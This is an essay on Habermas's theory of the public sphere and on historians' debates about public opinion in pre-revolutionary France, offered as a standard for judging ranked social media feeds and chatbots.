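# Habermas's public sphere as a test for algorithmic feeds and chatbots

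## Habermas's public sphere and the conditions it sets

The public sphere is the domain between private life and the state in which people discuss common matters and form opinions that bear on power. The German philosopher and sociologist Jürgen Habermas (1989) gave the term its current meaning in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, first published in German in 1962. Political theorists, historians and media scholars now use the idea, though not always in the same sense. Historians of the French Revolution revised it considerably to explain how "public opinion" became an authority before 1789. Media scholars have used it to assess newspapers, broadcasters and, more recently, the internet.

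A growing part of public discussion now passes through software. A ranked feed, the stream of posts a social media user scrolls through, comes from a recommender system, which predicts how that user will respond to each item and orders the items accordingly. A chatbot is a conversational system built on a large language model; people ask chatbots about the news and have them write arguments. Habermas's model of the public sphere is more exact, and odder, than the vague story of coffee houses and later decline. It is easy to have only that story in mind when asking whether discussion through feeds and chatbots still counts as a public sphere.

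### Display, debate, decline

In medieval Europe, according to Habermas, "public" described a lord's standing and had little to do with discussion. Lords displayed their power through badges, dress, bearing and formal speech, at jousts and on feast days. They represented their lordship, he writes, "not for but 'before' the people", who had to be present, but only as spectators. The court of Louis XIV took this furthest. The royal bed stood on a platform like a stage, with a barrier to hold back onlookers, and the king's getting up and going to bed were daily ceremonies. Habermas calls this "representative publicness", a term that can mislead modern readers because nobody represented anybody else in the way a member of parliament does.

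Then the state separated from the ruler, acquiring a standing army, a permanent administration and a budget distinct from the prince's household money. "Public" came to mean the state, and anyone who held no office was a private person. Meanwhile trade and news spread across regions, and governments began to regulate production that households had once managed themselves, so private people came to share an interest in the rules. Habermas defines the new, "bourgeois" public sphere as private people who come together as a public and argue with the authorities over those rules.

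Habermas stresses how unusual the new public's demand was. Estates (the nobility, clergy and towns) had long bargained with princes for a share of power. The merchants, officials and writers of the new public instead demanded that rulers justify their power to people who reason about it, which in principle changes what power is. They did this through what Habermas's translators call rational-critical debate, public argument in which reasons open to challenge settle a claim, rather than rank, force or money.

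People practised public debate on literature first. Once publishers had replaced patrons, anyone who could afford a book or a ticket could judge the work, and in the 1740s the French critic La Font argued that anyone had the right to judge an exhibited painting. London had 3,000 coffee houses by the first decade of the eighteenth century, each with its core of regulars. Joseph Addison and Richard Steele launched the periodical the *Tatler* in 1709 for these circles, which had become too numerous to keep in touch by talk alone. At Button's Coffee House, readers posted letters through the jaws of a lion's head on the wall, and each week the editor printed a selection, which the regulars then discussed. Salons played a similar role in Paris, where writers tried out their ideas before publishing them and the sons of counts sat with the sons of watchmakers.

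Political debate followed, first in Britain. Censorship before publication ended there in 1695, and from 1726 the opposition ran its own journal, the *Craftsman*, which routinely commented on government. Parliament resisted the reporting of its debates for decades, and in 1738 it declared that printing them even between sessions breached its privilege. John Wilkes, then an alderman of London, effectively ended that rule in 1771, but reporters got an official place in the gallery only in 1803. Habermas picks out a 1792 speech in which Charles James Fox, an opponent of William Pitt's government, told the Commons that he ought "to give the public the means of forming an opinion". Parliament had long tried to keep its debates secret, and Fox was telling it that politicians owed the public information.

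The second half of the book describes how this public sphere declined. From the 1830s, newspapers in Britain, France and the United States became primarily businesses. Habermas adopts a remark by the economist Karl Bücher that such a paper produces advertising space as a commodity and uses its editorial section to make the space saleable. Editors who had written for a cause became employees. Later, broadcasters and film companies turned a public that had argued about culture into one that consumed it. Habermas notes that eighteenth-century readers and concert-goers paid for the book or the ticket, but never for the conversation afterwards. By the 1950s, radio stations and publishers were selling the conversation too, as panel discussions with stars.

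Public relations completed the change in what "publicity" meant. The word had once meant exposing power to reasoned debate, and it came to mean winning goodwill. An advertiser openly addresses consumers, whereas a public relations office addresses citizens about the general good and hides its client's interest. Parties and ministries copied the method. Habermas called the result a "refeudalization", because large organisations once again displayed themselves before an audience that could only applaud or stay away.

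Joad Raymond Wren observed in History Today's *‘The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere’ review*, written after Habermas's death, that historians often take the "structural transformation" of the title to mean only the opening of the public sphere. Its later decline matters at least as much for feeds, because advertising money was shaping what reached the public well over a century before recommender systems existed.

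### Three criteria and what they are worth

Coffee houses, salons and the German "table societies" differed in size, membership and manners. Habermas finds three criteria that they nonetheless had in common.

Members disregarded status. Habermas specifies that they did not have to be equals, and they plainly were not, but they had to behave as though rank did not count during the discussion, so that the better argument could win even against a speaker of higher birth. Wealth was not supposed to matter either.

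They also debated matters on which church and state had held a monopoly of interpretation. These matters made up the domain of "common concern". The market helped open them to debate, because once a philosophical work or a symphony was for sale, buyers had to work out its meaning among themselves, without the church or court to explain it.

Last, the public was inclusive in principle. A circle might be very exclusive, but it could not become a closed clique, because it understood itself as part of a larger public of everyone who read, listened and watched.

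The obvious objection to that last criterion is that coffee houses admitted only men, and that half the population of England lived on the margins of subsistence at the start of the eighteenth century and could not have bought the literature even if they could read it. Habermas acknowledges this. He writes that a public sphere that excluded specific groups as such would not be a public sphere at all, but that entry in practice required property and education. Contemporaries reconciled these claims by supposing that anyone with ability and luck could acquire both property and education, which he considers false even for the early nineteenth century. Yet he refuses to call the idea of a public open to everyone merely ideology, writing that "if not realized, it was at least consequential." People built institutions on it, such as open courts and published debates, that others could later use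 to demand entry.

Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, argues that Habermas's book is an immanent critique, which holds a society to its own promises, and that critics misread it as an idealisation. Goode, in *Excavations*, similarly treats it as a frame of reference for comparing past and present, and thinks Habermas idealised the eighteenth century less than critics charge. Both seem right about the book. But if the criteria are promises that no actual public kept, we learn very little by showing that a feed breaks them. We would also need to know how badly the coffee houses and the pamphlet press broke them, and in which respects the feed is worse.

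### What makes an argument answerable

The 1962 book relies heavily on "the better argument" but does not explain much about what arguing involves. Habermas explained this later, chiefly in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), through the concept of a validity claim. Anyone who says something in earnest implicitly claims that it is true, that it is right to say in the circumstances, and that they mean it. A hearer may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker must then give reasons.

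Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that his willow is blocking the shared drain and that he ought to cut it back before winter. He can dispute the truth of what she says by replying that the drain runs along the other side of the house. He can dispute its rightness by replying that the landlord looks after the trees and she has no standing to ask. Or he can doubt her sincerity, because he suspects that she wants the view and doesn't care about the drain. She might answer the first challenge by lifting the manhole cover and the second by producing the lease. The third is harder to settle with reasons, and he will probably judge her sincerity by what she does after the tree is cut back.

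If she threatens to poison the tree instead, she is no longer offering him anything to assess. Habermas calls this strategic action, which aims at success, as opposed to communicative action, which aims at understanding. Fuchs objects to the vocabulary because an anonymous death threat online also conveys meaning, and a victim who replies that the police have been told has understood it. He would call the threat an instrumental form of communication. His objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't affect the distinction that matters for public debate, between giving hearers grounds and trying to move them by other means.

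Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, points out that Habermas never defined "validity claim" precisely. Habermas said that truth is one validity claim and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it, and Heath has to work out for himself what the analogy would require. The concept is therefore good enough for telling answerable statements from unanswerable ones, but it would be rash to build a numerical score on it. It also assumes that every claim was made by someone who can be asked about it, which nobody needed to spell out in 1981.

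### From an epoch to a function

In his preface, Habermas calls the bourgeois public sphere a category typical of an epoch, and says that one cannot remove it from its history and apply it to any number of situations that look formally alike. Read strictly, this would rule out testing social media against it.

His later work loosens the restriction by asking what a public sphere does for a democracy in any period. Sixty years after the book, Habermas (2022) argues in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* that modern states can no longer justify their authority by divine right or a shared religion. They can rely only on a procedure, which convinces people because everyone affected takes part as an equal and decisions depend on prior discussion that brings out the relevant topics, information and arguments. In a large country, only parliaments and similar bodies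 properly combine equal participation with this kind of discussion. The public sphere has the narrower role of being the one place where all voters can form opinions, and it makes no binding decisions. Voters then elect a parliament, parliament legislates, and the public can criticize the results. In his view, citizens' influence over this process depends on how far the mass media enlighten them.

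Habermas rejects the common misreading that discussion oriented to agreement should look like a friendly university seminar. "To argue is to contradict," he writes, and a consensus in the wider public is "in any case unattainable". People who think they are right about something will fight harder than people who are only haggling. All he requires beforehand is agreement on the principles of the constitution, without which a losing minority would have no reason to accept a vote. This is a change of emphasis from 1962, when he described debate in the classical public sphere as producing a consensus about what was necessary in everyone's interest. On the later view, a furious quarrel online is not in itself a sign that the public sphere is failing, but citizens need to be able to see it as a dispute over better reasons, and as one that has consequences.

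The other change concerns the media. In the 2022 essay, journalists and the companies that produce and distribute their work form the infrastructure of the public sphere. This infrastructure determines the scope of public communication, meaning whom it reaches, and its deliberative quality, meaning how far participants give reasons, take up other people's arguments and stay open to correction. Habermas admits that researchers struggle to measure deliberative quality even in committees and courts, let alone across a country.

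### Six conditions

The six conditions below are this reference's own summary of what Habermas asks for, drawn from texts that span sixty years. He never listed them himself, and another reader could reasonably divide them differently.

1. Open access. In a short encyclopedia article, Habermas (1989), in *The Public Sphere*, says that all citizens have guaranteed access, and the 1962 book makes the public sphere stand or fall with this principle. Access means that nobody faces a bar to following the discussion or joining it. It need not mean that everyone talks.

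2. Disregard of status. This is the first of the 1962 criteria, unchanged. A contribution should count for its reasons and not for who makes it.

3. Shared topics. The 1962 criterion of common concern is mostly about which matters people may question. In the 2022 essay the stress moves to attention: the public sphere should direct all citizens to the same topics, so that each can judge the issues that need deciding. The condition covers both, though the second is the one that feeds put in doubt.

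4. Answerable speakers. The source is the theory of validity claims, with support from the end of the 1962 book, where Habermas adopts four tests of a public from the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. One of them is that people can answer back at once, and to some effect, when anyone expresses an opinion in public.

5. Independence from state and market. The early circles were supposed to suspend the laws of both. Mills's tests include autonomy from authoritative institutions, and Habermas (2006) makes it a critical condition of deliberative politics that a self-regulating media system gain independence from its social environments. The same article adds a second condition, feedback from anonymous audiences, which belongs partly here and partly under the next heading.

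6. An opinion that is really the public's and reaches power. Habermas separates an opinion that people form in debate from one that organisations stage for them to applaud. Mills adds that opinion must find an outlet in effective action, against the prevailing authorities if necessary. The encyclopedia article describes the task of public opinion as criticism and control of the state.

Habermas's conditions can conflict. In the encyclopedia article, he writes that when the press and propaganda brought people from beyond the middle class into the public during the nineteenth century, the public lost its exclusivity and also the coherence that common institutions and a fairly high standard of education had given it. A test that used only one condition would miss either the gain in access or the loss of coherence.

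Independence from the market cannot mean that nobody earns money, because writers escaped their patrons by selling to the market. Habermas distinguishes a market that distributes works from one that decides what goes into them. The early political papers charged for copies, and many still lost money.

Habermas does not expect any public to meet these conditions fully. He wrote in 1962 that public opinion can be defined only comparatively, by degree, and in 2022 that both scope and quality had been "anything but satisfactory" before digital media arrived. The question for feeds and chatbots is therefore how far they meet each condition, rather than whether they fail it.

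### Habermas on platforms

Habermas himself tries to apply the model to social media in his 2022 essay. He argues that digital networks make everyone a potential author, as printing made everyone a potential reader. Old media separated known, responsible authors and editors from an anonymous audience, whereas platforms let anyone address anyone. At first this seemed to fulfil the old promise of inclusion. Habermas grants that it gave the women who protested against Lukashenko in Belarus a means of organising, but it also gave one to radical right-wing networks.

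The drawback is the loss of the editorial function, by which Habermas means that professionals choose and check what they publish and answer for it. Platforms offer no substitute. Part of his complaint is provisional, since people have to learn to be authors, and he asks how long it took until everyone could read. If the comparison holds, some of the current problems come from inexperience, though he doesn't estimate how long the learning might take.

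Habermas worries most about a change in how people perceive the public sphere. Users address strangers in a tone that people once kept for private letters, and gather approval in likes and comments. They form circles that welcome agreeing voices and shut out the rest. He calls these spaces semi-public because they are neither private correspondence nor fully public. To people inside one, the general public sphere of newspapers and broadcasters no longer looks like a space for everyone, but like one more rival camp. In his view, the United States had reached this point under Donald Trump, when for almost half the population political statements no longer worked as claims that people could criticise and defend. He is less concerned about the quantity of false news than about the loss of any common way to identify it as false.

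Habermas acknowledges that his evidence is weaker than his diagnosis. A long-running German survey shows the reach of printed newspapers and magazines falling from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020, and from 40 to 6 per cent among people aged 14 to 29. Television and radio held up. In a European Union survey from the end of 2019, 77 per cent of respondents named television as a main source of national political news and 20 per cent named social media. These figures show a move away from print, but they cannot show that people have withdrawn into like-minded groups or stopped believing in a common public. On that central point, Habermas writes that "we lack the data to test this hypothesis".

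He is also inconsistent about what platforms do. In one passage the companies "neither produce, nor edit nor select" and merely connect people. A few pages later he calls that picture naïve or at least incomplete, because algorithms steer Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter and are far from neutral. The second passage is better, because a company that decides which of several thousand posts a user sees first is selecting, whether or not anyone there has read them. But Habermas does not go into how the ranking works before proposing that platforms be liable for the news they spread, even though they have not written or edited it. He treats this as a constitutional requirement, not a policy preference, because he thinks democracy depends on a media structure that keeps the public sphere inclusive and its opinions deliberative.

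The essay does not discuss chatbots, and Habermas died on 14 March 2026. His account of platforms does not easily apply to them. It describes companies that carry other people's words, and he argues that these companies should be liable because a carrier cannot escape all of a journalist's duties. A chatbot composes the words itself, so the company behind it cannot claim to be only a carrier, and readers have no human author to ask for reasons.

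## Public opinion as a political invention in pre-revolutionary France

In Habermas's history, merchants, officials and writers learned to argue with one another and then turned their arguments on the state. In the 1980s, several historians of France argued instead that "the public" began in politics, as something people in a political fight appealed to when nobody could have said exactly who belonged to it.

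Historians of the French Revolution had their own reasons for reading Habermas. For much of the twentieth century, many of them had explained the Revolution in Marxist terms, as the victory of a rising bourgeoisie over a feudal order. Alfred Cobban and George Taylor attacked the categories of that explanation, and from the late 1970s François Furet and others looked for a replacement. They settled on political culture, the shared language, practices and assumptions through which people in a society make political claims on one another, and asked how the subjects of an absolute king had learned to make such claims on him. Van Damme (2007), in *Farewell Habermas ?*, attributes the speed with which these historians took up the public sphere partly to the Revolution's bicentenary in 1989. Habermas was an odd choice for them, since he had written in the Marxist tradition and called class interest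 the basis of public opinion. They adopted his concept of public opinion but mostly left out its basis in class.

### The king's secret

The most influential version of the argument is in Baker and Sené (1987), *Politique et opinion publique sous l'Ancien Régime*, an article by the historian Keith Michael Baker, translated into French by Jean-François Sené. Baker starts from the official theory of absolute monarchy, in which France was a society of orders, provinces, towns and guilds, each with privileges to defend, and only the king stood for the whole. The king was therefore the only public person, meaning that he alone could decide among competing claims what the general good required.

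A king who did not want to rule arbitrarily had to take advice, and there were approved ways of giving it. His council advised him, subjects could petition him, and the parlements could send him written protests against his laws, called remonstrances. The parlements were high courts that registered royal edicts. A remonstrance was advice from the officers of one court to their master, and they had no right to publish it or even show it to another parlement. The king was the only person to address, because only he had the job of making decisions for society. That is why people called government "the king's secret", and why open debate on policy by anyone without authority was illegal.

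The arrangement began to fail in the 1750s in a dispute over the sacraments. Jansenism was a strict movement among French Catholics, and the pope had condemned its teaching on grace. Some clergy refused the sacraments to people they suspected of Jansenism, so parishioners could die without the last rites. Magistrates in the parlements took the Jansenists' side. Louis XV could not get either the clergy or the courts to obey him, and both ignored his 1754 order that everyone keep silent on the matter.

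This quarrel was more dangerous to the king than most because, since the religious wars of the sixteenth century, the main justification for absolute power had been that it stopped religious disputes from wrecking the state. Each time Louis XV asserted his authority and failed, he drew more attention to the question of what that authority was for. Meanwhile, illegal copies of the remonstrances found eager readers, pamphlets multiplied, and there was seditious talk among the poor of Paris. The *Gazette de Leyde*, a French-language newspaper printed in the Dutch Republic, reported the affair to readers in France.

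The next subject was royal finance. In 1763 the Crown had to ask the parlements and other courts directly for ideas on tax reform, and writers with no official position began to publish their own schemes. In a declaration of 1764 the Crown complained that these writers printed their proposals instead of submitting them to the people entitled to judge them. It banned the printing, sale and hawking of anything about reforming the royal finances or about their past, present or future administration. The parlement of Dijon, prompted by the economist Dupont de Nemours, replied that almost any subject touches on administration, that no ban could hold back the pamphlets, and that public discussion of administration was worth having. The legal writer Prost de Royer later called the ban a vain precaution, because foreign printers were eager to print everything and often garbled it.

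By 1771, when Chancellor Maupeou moved to break the power of the parlements, the two sides were fighting an open pamphlet war. The writer Louise d'Épinay expected everyone to want to look into the constitution of the state and to question things nobody had dared to think about before, and she considered the damage irreparable.

Around 1760, Jacob-Nicolas Moreau, a writer paid by the government, advised that the Crown had lost the public to the parlements and would have to adopt its opponents' methods to win it back. Over the following decades, ministers became skilled at publishing anonymous pamphlets. The preambles to royal edicts grew longer as officials explained and defended policies they might once have simply announced.

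By pleading its case to the public, the Crown accepted that the public could judge it, a concession no pamphleteer could have forced. Its opponents accepted the same when they made their own appeals. Baker concludes that the royal government unintentionally conspired with its opposition to move supreme authority from the king to the public.

Members of "the public", this new judge, had access to print, but its social make-up otherwise stayed vague until the king summoned the Estates General, the assembly of the three orders that met in 1789. Baker treats the public as a political construct, an abstract court of appeal that people invoked when the old order could no longer settle their claims. He compares it with a change in diplomacy at the start of the century, when states at war began to print propaganda addressed to a European "public" because Christendom could no longer bind them.

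Habermas had the public sphere take shape "within the tension-charged field between state and society", as the means by which the bourgeoisie sought to limit royal power. Baker thinks Habermas underrated the political opposition that already existed inside the old regime. Magistrates, bishops, ministers and their hired writers first made "the public" matter in France. They were arguing within the monarchy's own institutions, and few of them wanted to replace the monarchy.

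### A politics without politics

England, with its parties, opposition and free press, gave the French an example of open political contest that alarmed many of them. Montesquieu admired English liberty in *The Spirit of the Laws*, but he also described the nation as always overheated and more easily led by its passions than by reason. Véron de Forbonnais, an early critic, replied in 1753 that such agitation was like the strength a fever gives a sick man before it kills him. The London riots of the 1760s and 1770s added to the alarm. In 1786 the royalist Dubois de Launay still called the English system a "stormy and bizarre government", although by then English newspapers circulated in France almost without restriction and the parlements looked more and more like an opposition party. According to Baker, the French needed a way to accept the public as a judge without accepting English-style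 conflict.

French writers made public opinion a political idea by changing the meaning of an existing phrase. Rousseau, in the 1750s, used it in a social sense, for a people's shared sense of what was honourable, which made and ruined reputations. His favourite example was duelling, which continued despite the law because public opinion required it. Most French writers used the phrase in roughly that way until about 1780, but from around 1770 some gave it a political meaning. In an edition of 1767, the moralist Duclos added a paragraph claiming that men of letters form public opinion and that it sooner or later overturns every despotism. In a remonstrance of 1775, the magistrate Malesherbes told the new king, Louis XVI, that his officials needed three restraints: the laws, appeal to a higher authority, and public opinion, meaning open discussion of government in print. He argued that such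 discussion could do for a large country what an assembly had done for the ancient Franks. The king had the remonstrance struck from the court's registers, but it was printed four years later.

Jacques Necker, a Genevan banker who ran Louis XVI's finances, tried to govern by this idea. In a confidential memorandum of 1778, he told the king that the parlements were dangerous only because they believed public opinion was behind them. The king could either take that support away or prepare for endless fights. Necker proposed provincial assemblies, which would remove the abuses that the magistrates lived off. He also proposed making some of the state's finances public because, as a banker, he knew that the English government borrowed easily partly because it published its accounts. In 1781 his enemies printed the memorandum to embarrass him.

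In the same year Necker published the *Compte rendu*, an account of the royal finances addressed to the king and sold to the public. By contemporary report, it sold 3,000 copies on the first day and then 10,000 a week. Historians still argue over whether the figures were honest, and most buyers had no way of checking them. Baker thinks the publication was radical all the same. The Crown had forbidden anyone to print about its finances seventeen years earlier, and now its own minister had opened them to public discussion.

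The foreign minister, Vergennes, wrote to Louis XVI that in a monarchy the king speaks and everyone obeys, and that the *Compte rendu* was a "pure appeal to the people" whose effects nobody could foresee. He thought publishing accounts suited the English, a restless and calculating people, but insulted the French, who trusted their kings. He had weakened this complaint himself by sponsoring propaganda to win support for the rebellious American colonies, including extracts from Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, which attacked monarchy.

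Necker's 1784 book on the administration of French finances, written to defend his record, contains his fullest account of public opinion. Jacques Peuchet, who compiled the volumes on police and municipal government for the *Encyclopédie méthodique*, extended that account in 1789. Baker reads the two accounts together and finds seven features of public opinion.

Necker and Peuchet thought public opinion was a product of society. Necker called it the spirit of society, which grows out of people's constant dealings with one another, and Peuchet believed the ancients had never known it. They also thought it had no means of compulsion. Necker described it as an invisible power "without treasury, guard or army" that still gives laws to the city, the court and even the palaces of kings. They saw it as a tribunal before which men of every rank must appear, and thought that even princes defer to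 it, some because they want to be popular and others without noticing, through the influence of the people around them.

They also held that public opinion is calm. Necker wrote that it had been unknown while factions divided the country, because people who can only love or hate cannot unite around a feeling as quiet as esteem. Peuchet reversed the causation and attributed the century's stability to public opinion. They also considered it durable, a strange claim since "opinion" had long been the standard word for whatever is fickle and subjective. Necker told ministers to ignore the brief excitements of particular circles and to yield only to an opinion that reason, time and general agreement had confirmed.

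Both men thought this steadiness came from reason, so public opinion could be only as good as the public's knowledge. Necker concluded that a king should explain himself in the preambles to his laws. Peuchet went much further, arguing that writers had become the true legislators, because the views of enlightened men win followers and become the general wish.

The last feature is that public opinion belongs especially to France, a country neither enslaved nor fully free. Necker wrote that under a despot everything depends on the master's will, while citizens of republics follow orators or secretly enjoy disagreeing with everyone else. Peuchet added that public opinion works too slowly for a free people and that slaves lack the strength to use it.

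Baker calls the result "a politics without politics", which allowed the French to check arbitrary power without parties, passions or a struggle for office. This was a wishful description of France in the 1780s. Necker praised the calm of public opinion after his enemies had run a pamphlet campaign of personal abuse against him. The same market sold scandalous attacks on the court, which some historians count among the causes of the Revolution. But Necker had good reason to prefer a judge that would approve of sound ministers and never form a party.

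In 1962 Habermas expected debate to produce a consensus, which is close to Necker's and Peuchet's picture of public opinion and much calmer than English politics ever was. He later accepted lasting disagreement, which moved him towards the quarrelsome English model that had frightened the French. Montesquieu had gone further. He thought that in a free nation it often does not matter whether people reason well or badly, as long as they reason, because liberty comes out of the arguing itself. Anyone who judges a public by the quality of its arguments has to explain why Montesquieu was wrong.

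### Who was the public?

Once both sides accepted public opinion as a tribunal, they fought over its verdict. In September 1788 the Paris parlement cited public opinion to justify its demand that two ministers be punished. The journalist Simon-Nicolas-Henri Linguet, a bitter opponent of the magistrates, urged Louis XVI not to let this "phantom" alarm him and assured him that true public opinion was not against him. Linguet had spent years appealing to public opinion himself, and he objected to the magistrates' use of it, not to the idea itself. Moreau, still defending the monarchy in 1789, remarked that the pamphlets might be countless but that one could easily count their authors.

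The historian Mona Ozouf gave this polemical side more weight than Baker did. Chisick (2002), in *Public Opinion and Political Culture in France*, reports that she identified particular groups, the men of letters and the parlements, who carried public opinion and spoke in its name. She also found that the phrase covered two incompatible ideas, one of a single, authoritative opinion from which any dissent is an error, and the other of a plural opinion that consists of the differences themselves. Ozouf argued that the single version won during the Revolution, and used this to help explain the severity of the Terror.

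Chisick doubts that the idea of a single public opinion led to the Terror. Before 1789, believers in that idea had no police or army, so unlike the Jacobins they never had to decide what to do with people who disagreed. He adds that liberal governments with a pluralist idea of opinion also use force freely in a crisis. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't refute Ozouf's observation that the phrase "public opinion" covered two different things. Necker's calm tribunal clearly belongs to the first, and Linguet came close to the second when he wrote that publicity consists in the division of voices.

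Roger Chartier, a historian of books and reading, moved the emphasis from words to practices. In Van Damme's summary, Chartier thought that political culture included not only the ideologies whose history Baker had told, but also the settings where people tried out democratic forms of association and the intellectual circles where they learned to criticise. On this view, a reader who had never come across the phrase "public opinion" could still acquire the habits of a public by discussing a book with people of different rank or hearing a text criticised. Chartier nonetheless agreed with Baker that the eighteenth-century public was a conceptual entity and not a social group. Chisick notes that Chartier was unsure whether the public gained its influence because of that vagueness or in spite of it.

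Colin Jones objected on economic grounds in a 1996 study of the *Affiches*, provincial advertising papers that carried notices for remedies and medical services among much else. He found in them what he called a community of "citizen-consumers", mostly middle-class men and women who met as buyers and sellers in print. Van Damme reads the study as an attack on historians who had taken the economy out of the Revolution's origins. Jones's study also corrects Habermas, who had paid little attention to commercial advertising before about 1820. If Jones is right, advertising helped form the French public from early on, which makes it hard to treat the market as a later arrival that spoiled that public.

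Chisick's own, more basic objection is that Baker has dropped all discussion of the social basis of public opinion. Baker once explained that analysing these events in conventional Marxist terms of class gained little. Chisick thinks there is another reason. A historian who asks who the public were soon finds that they disagreed and that most of the population was not among them. An opinion that is divided and partial cannot be the voice of reason for everybody, so public opinion can no longer be presented as a grand tribunal.

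Some contemporaries had tried to identify the public. During the crisis before the Revolution, Linguet published an article asking which part of the public had the right to form public opinion. He ruled out the poor because they did not know their own interests, and the elites because they knew theirs too well. He settled on the views of the majority, provided that the press was free, though he obviously expected the majority to agree with him. In a 1780s essay called "Monsieur le public", the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier asked "Does the public exist?" and imagined telling a powerful man that the public disapproved of him. The man replies that he has his own public, which approves. Mercier then describes a portrait of the public as a gentleman with a sword, gold braid, red heels and a skullcap, whose clothes and reasoning are equally incoherent. By the end of the essay, Mercier again believes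 in a small public that judges truly. He gave up that belief too after the Revolution and a period in prison during the Terror.

Chisick points out that Baker quotes Mercier on the irresistible force of public opinion but omits these doubts, which appear in the same book. The omission is a weakness in Baker's account. He takes his fullest definition from a minister defending his record and from a theorist of administration who admired the minister. A definition taken from Mercier would have been very different.

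The charge about the social basis is less damaging than it sounds. Baker mentions rising literacy, the commercial growth of the press and the integration of the kingdom, though only in a single sentence, and he describes the last decades of the old regime as a series of struggles over which group the word "public" referred to. Linguet and Mercier could support his account as easily as Chisick's. The two historians are partly answering different questions, since Baker asks what people could achieve by appealing to the public, while Chisick asks what French people thought. Someone who reads only Baker may conclude that the answer to the first question settles the second, and Chisick is right to warn against that.

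He is also right that printed political quarrels were nothing new. Thousands of pamphlets appeared during the Fronde, the revolts of 1648 to 1653, and an earlier pamphlet war took place in the 1610s. Baker's claim therefore has to be narrower, that after 1750 the Crown and its critics began to treat "the public" as a source of legitimacy in its own right. The changed meaning of "public opinion" is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that the appeals changed what the government did. Still, the longer preambles and the published accounts suggest that ministers at least felt obliged to give reasons.

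### Speaking as everyone

Mah (2000) argues in *Phantasies of the Public Sphere* that "the public" is a fiction through which one group speaks as everyone. The group's members have to hide their particular identity so that their demands no longer sound like those of lawyers, nobles or merchants. Habermas's coffee houses and salons had encouraged historians to think of the public sphere as a collection of places, and by the late 1990s they were publishing study after study of particular sites. Mah thought this approach missed the fiction, because a place exists whether or not anyone believes in it, and various groups can enter it and state their own interests.

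The magistrates of the parlements were a privileged body, and in Chisick's judgement their own interests did as much as constitutional principle to drive their quarrel with Maupeou. Yet they presented themselves as defending the nation's liberties, and for years much of the reading public accepted this. In 1788 Linguet tried to draw attention back to their particular interests, accusing them of pursuing the ends of an aristocracy and passing off their excesses as public opinion.

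A pamphleteer in Paris could claim to speak for the public, but peasants who complained about their own village spoke only for themselves, however many of them there were. In the spring of 1789 nearly every parish and corporate body in France drew up a list of grievances, a *cahier de doléances*, for the Estates General. They probably wrote about 60,000, and more than half survive. Historians have worried that the lists reflect the views of lawyers and local notables, but recent studies find that most reflect the villagers' own concerns, though peasants may have asked for less than they wanted because modest requests were safer. No other source comes so close to recording what the whole population wanted. Yet Chisick observes that most of the lists do not qualify as public opinion in the eighteenth-century sense, because each was written on behalf of a particular village, guild or order.

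The public was a fiction, but not merely a lie. The literary scholar Michael Warner argues in *Publics and Counterpublics* that a public is always partly circular, because addressing an audience as though it already exists helps to bring it together. The result is "as much notional as empirical", and a society can contain any number of such publics. Before Necker published his *Compte rendu* in 1781, no large body of people in France followed the royal accounts, since the law had forbidden anyone to write about them. Necker wrote as if such a body existed, and within weeks thousands of people had bought the book and were arguing about it. Popular support forced the king to recall Necker in 1788, and Paris rose in revolt when the king dismissed him again in July 1789.

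Nobody can test whether an opinion is really the public's by first identifying the public and then checking whether a spokesman has reported it correctly, because a public is partly made by those who claim to speak for it. Pollsters, and people who use software to count or simulate opinion, also help to make the public when they decide who will stand for everyone. An observer can still check who makes the claim, what they base it on, and whether the people they speak for can contradict them. Some people in pre-revolutionary France could do so, such as Linguet, who was able to answer the Paris parlement in print within weeks, but the great majority of the people in whose name both sides argued had no means of answering either.

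## What the eighteenth-century public sphere lacked

Necker described a calm public whose judgement rested on reason and time. Historians who have studied the legal briefs, books and police files of the same decades describe people who brawled in the street to get the latest account of a fraud or an adultery. The public these historians found is the better eighteenth-century comparison for feeds and chatbots, because the one Necker described existed mainly in print.

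### Scandal in print

In *Private Lives and Public Affairs* (1993), the historian Sarah Maza studied the briefs that lawyers wrote for the parties in famous court cases. Officially a brief was a private document for the judges, who decided behind closed doors, but lawyers had their briefs printed, and no censor read them first. Maza found in a bookseller's journal that press runs reached 6,000 to 10,000 copies in the 1770s and 20,000 in the 1780s, more than for most other printed matter. Crowds mobbed booksellers' shops and lawyers' houses when an eagerly awaited brief came out, and several people might read each copy. Some litigants gave copies away. Maza's 1987 article *Le Tribunal de la nation* notes that the guardian of a young count had 500 copies printed and planned to sell only 200, at thirty sous each, to recover his costs.

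Lawyers borrowed their plots from the theatre and the sentimental novel. In their briefs, wealthy noblemen were always in debt and lying, and royal mistresses always had lurid pasts. In the early 1770s, the count of Morangiès fought a family of commoners in court, and lawyers for both sides published their arguments. Linguet, who would later tell Louis XVI not to fear the "phantom" of public opinion, wrote for the count. Delacroix, a lawyer for the family, reported that 3,000 copies of his first brief had not satisfied the public's curiosity. Lawyers usually saved the political lesson for the last pages. In the 1770s they presented powerful men's quarrels with commoners as parables of tyranny, and in the 1780s they compared broken marriages to a broken social contract.

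The Diamond Necklace affair of 1785 and 1786 did the most damage to the monarchy. According to the Center for History and New Media's edition of *Memorandum to Her Majesty the Queen Concerning the Diamond Necklace Affair*, a court schemer, Jeanne de la Motte, persuaded Cardinal de Rohan to buy an elaborate necklace for Marie-Antoinette, who knew nothing about it. The Paris parlement acquitted the cardinal. The queen was not a party to the case, so no lawyer published a brief for her, and her reputation suffered for someone else's fraud.

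Maza takes up a part of Habermas's theory that historians usually overlook, in which private people first formed a public as readers, by discussing love, marriage and the upbringing of children. She does not treat all this as a distraction from serious debate. If she is right, people learned to judge ministers partly by judging husbands. Her evidence that readers wanted the briefs is strong, but she acknowledges that her account of what readers concluded from them relies heavily on close analysis of the briefs themselves.

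Political news travelled in a more disorderly way. Darnton (2000), in *An Early Information Society*, describes how Parisians learned the news around 1750, when the government allowed no newspaper to report on public affairs. They could go to a large chestnut tree in the gardens of the Palais-Royal, where newsmongers passed on what they claimed to have heard from a servant or in an antechamber at Versailles. Guests at Madame Doublet's salon handled news more carefully. Each morning one of her servants went from house to house asking for news. The guests then added to two registers, one for reliable reports and the other for gossip, and discussed the entries. Copyists sold the results to subscribers in the provinces for six livres a month.

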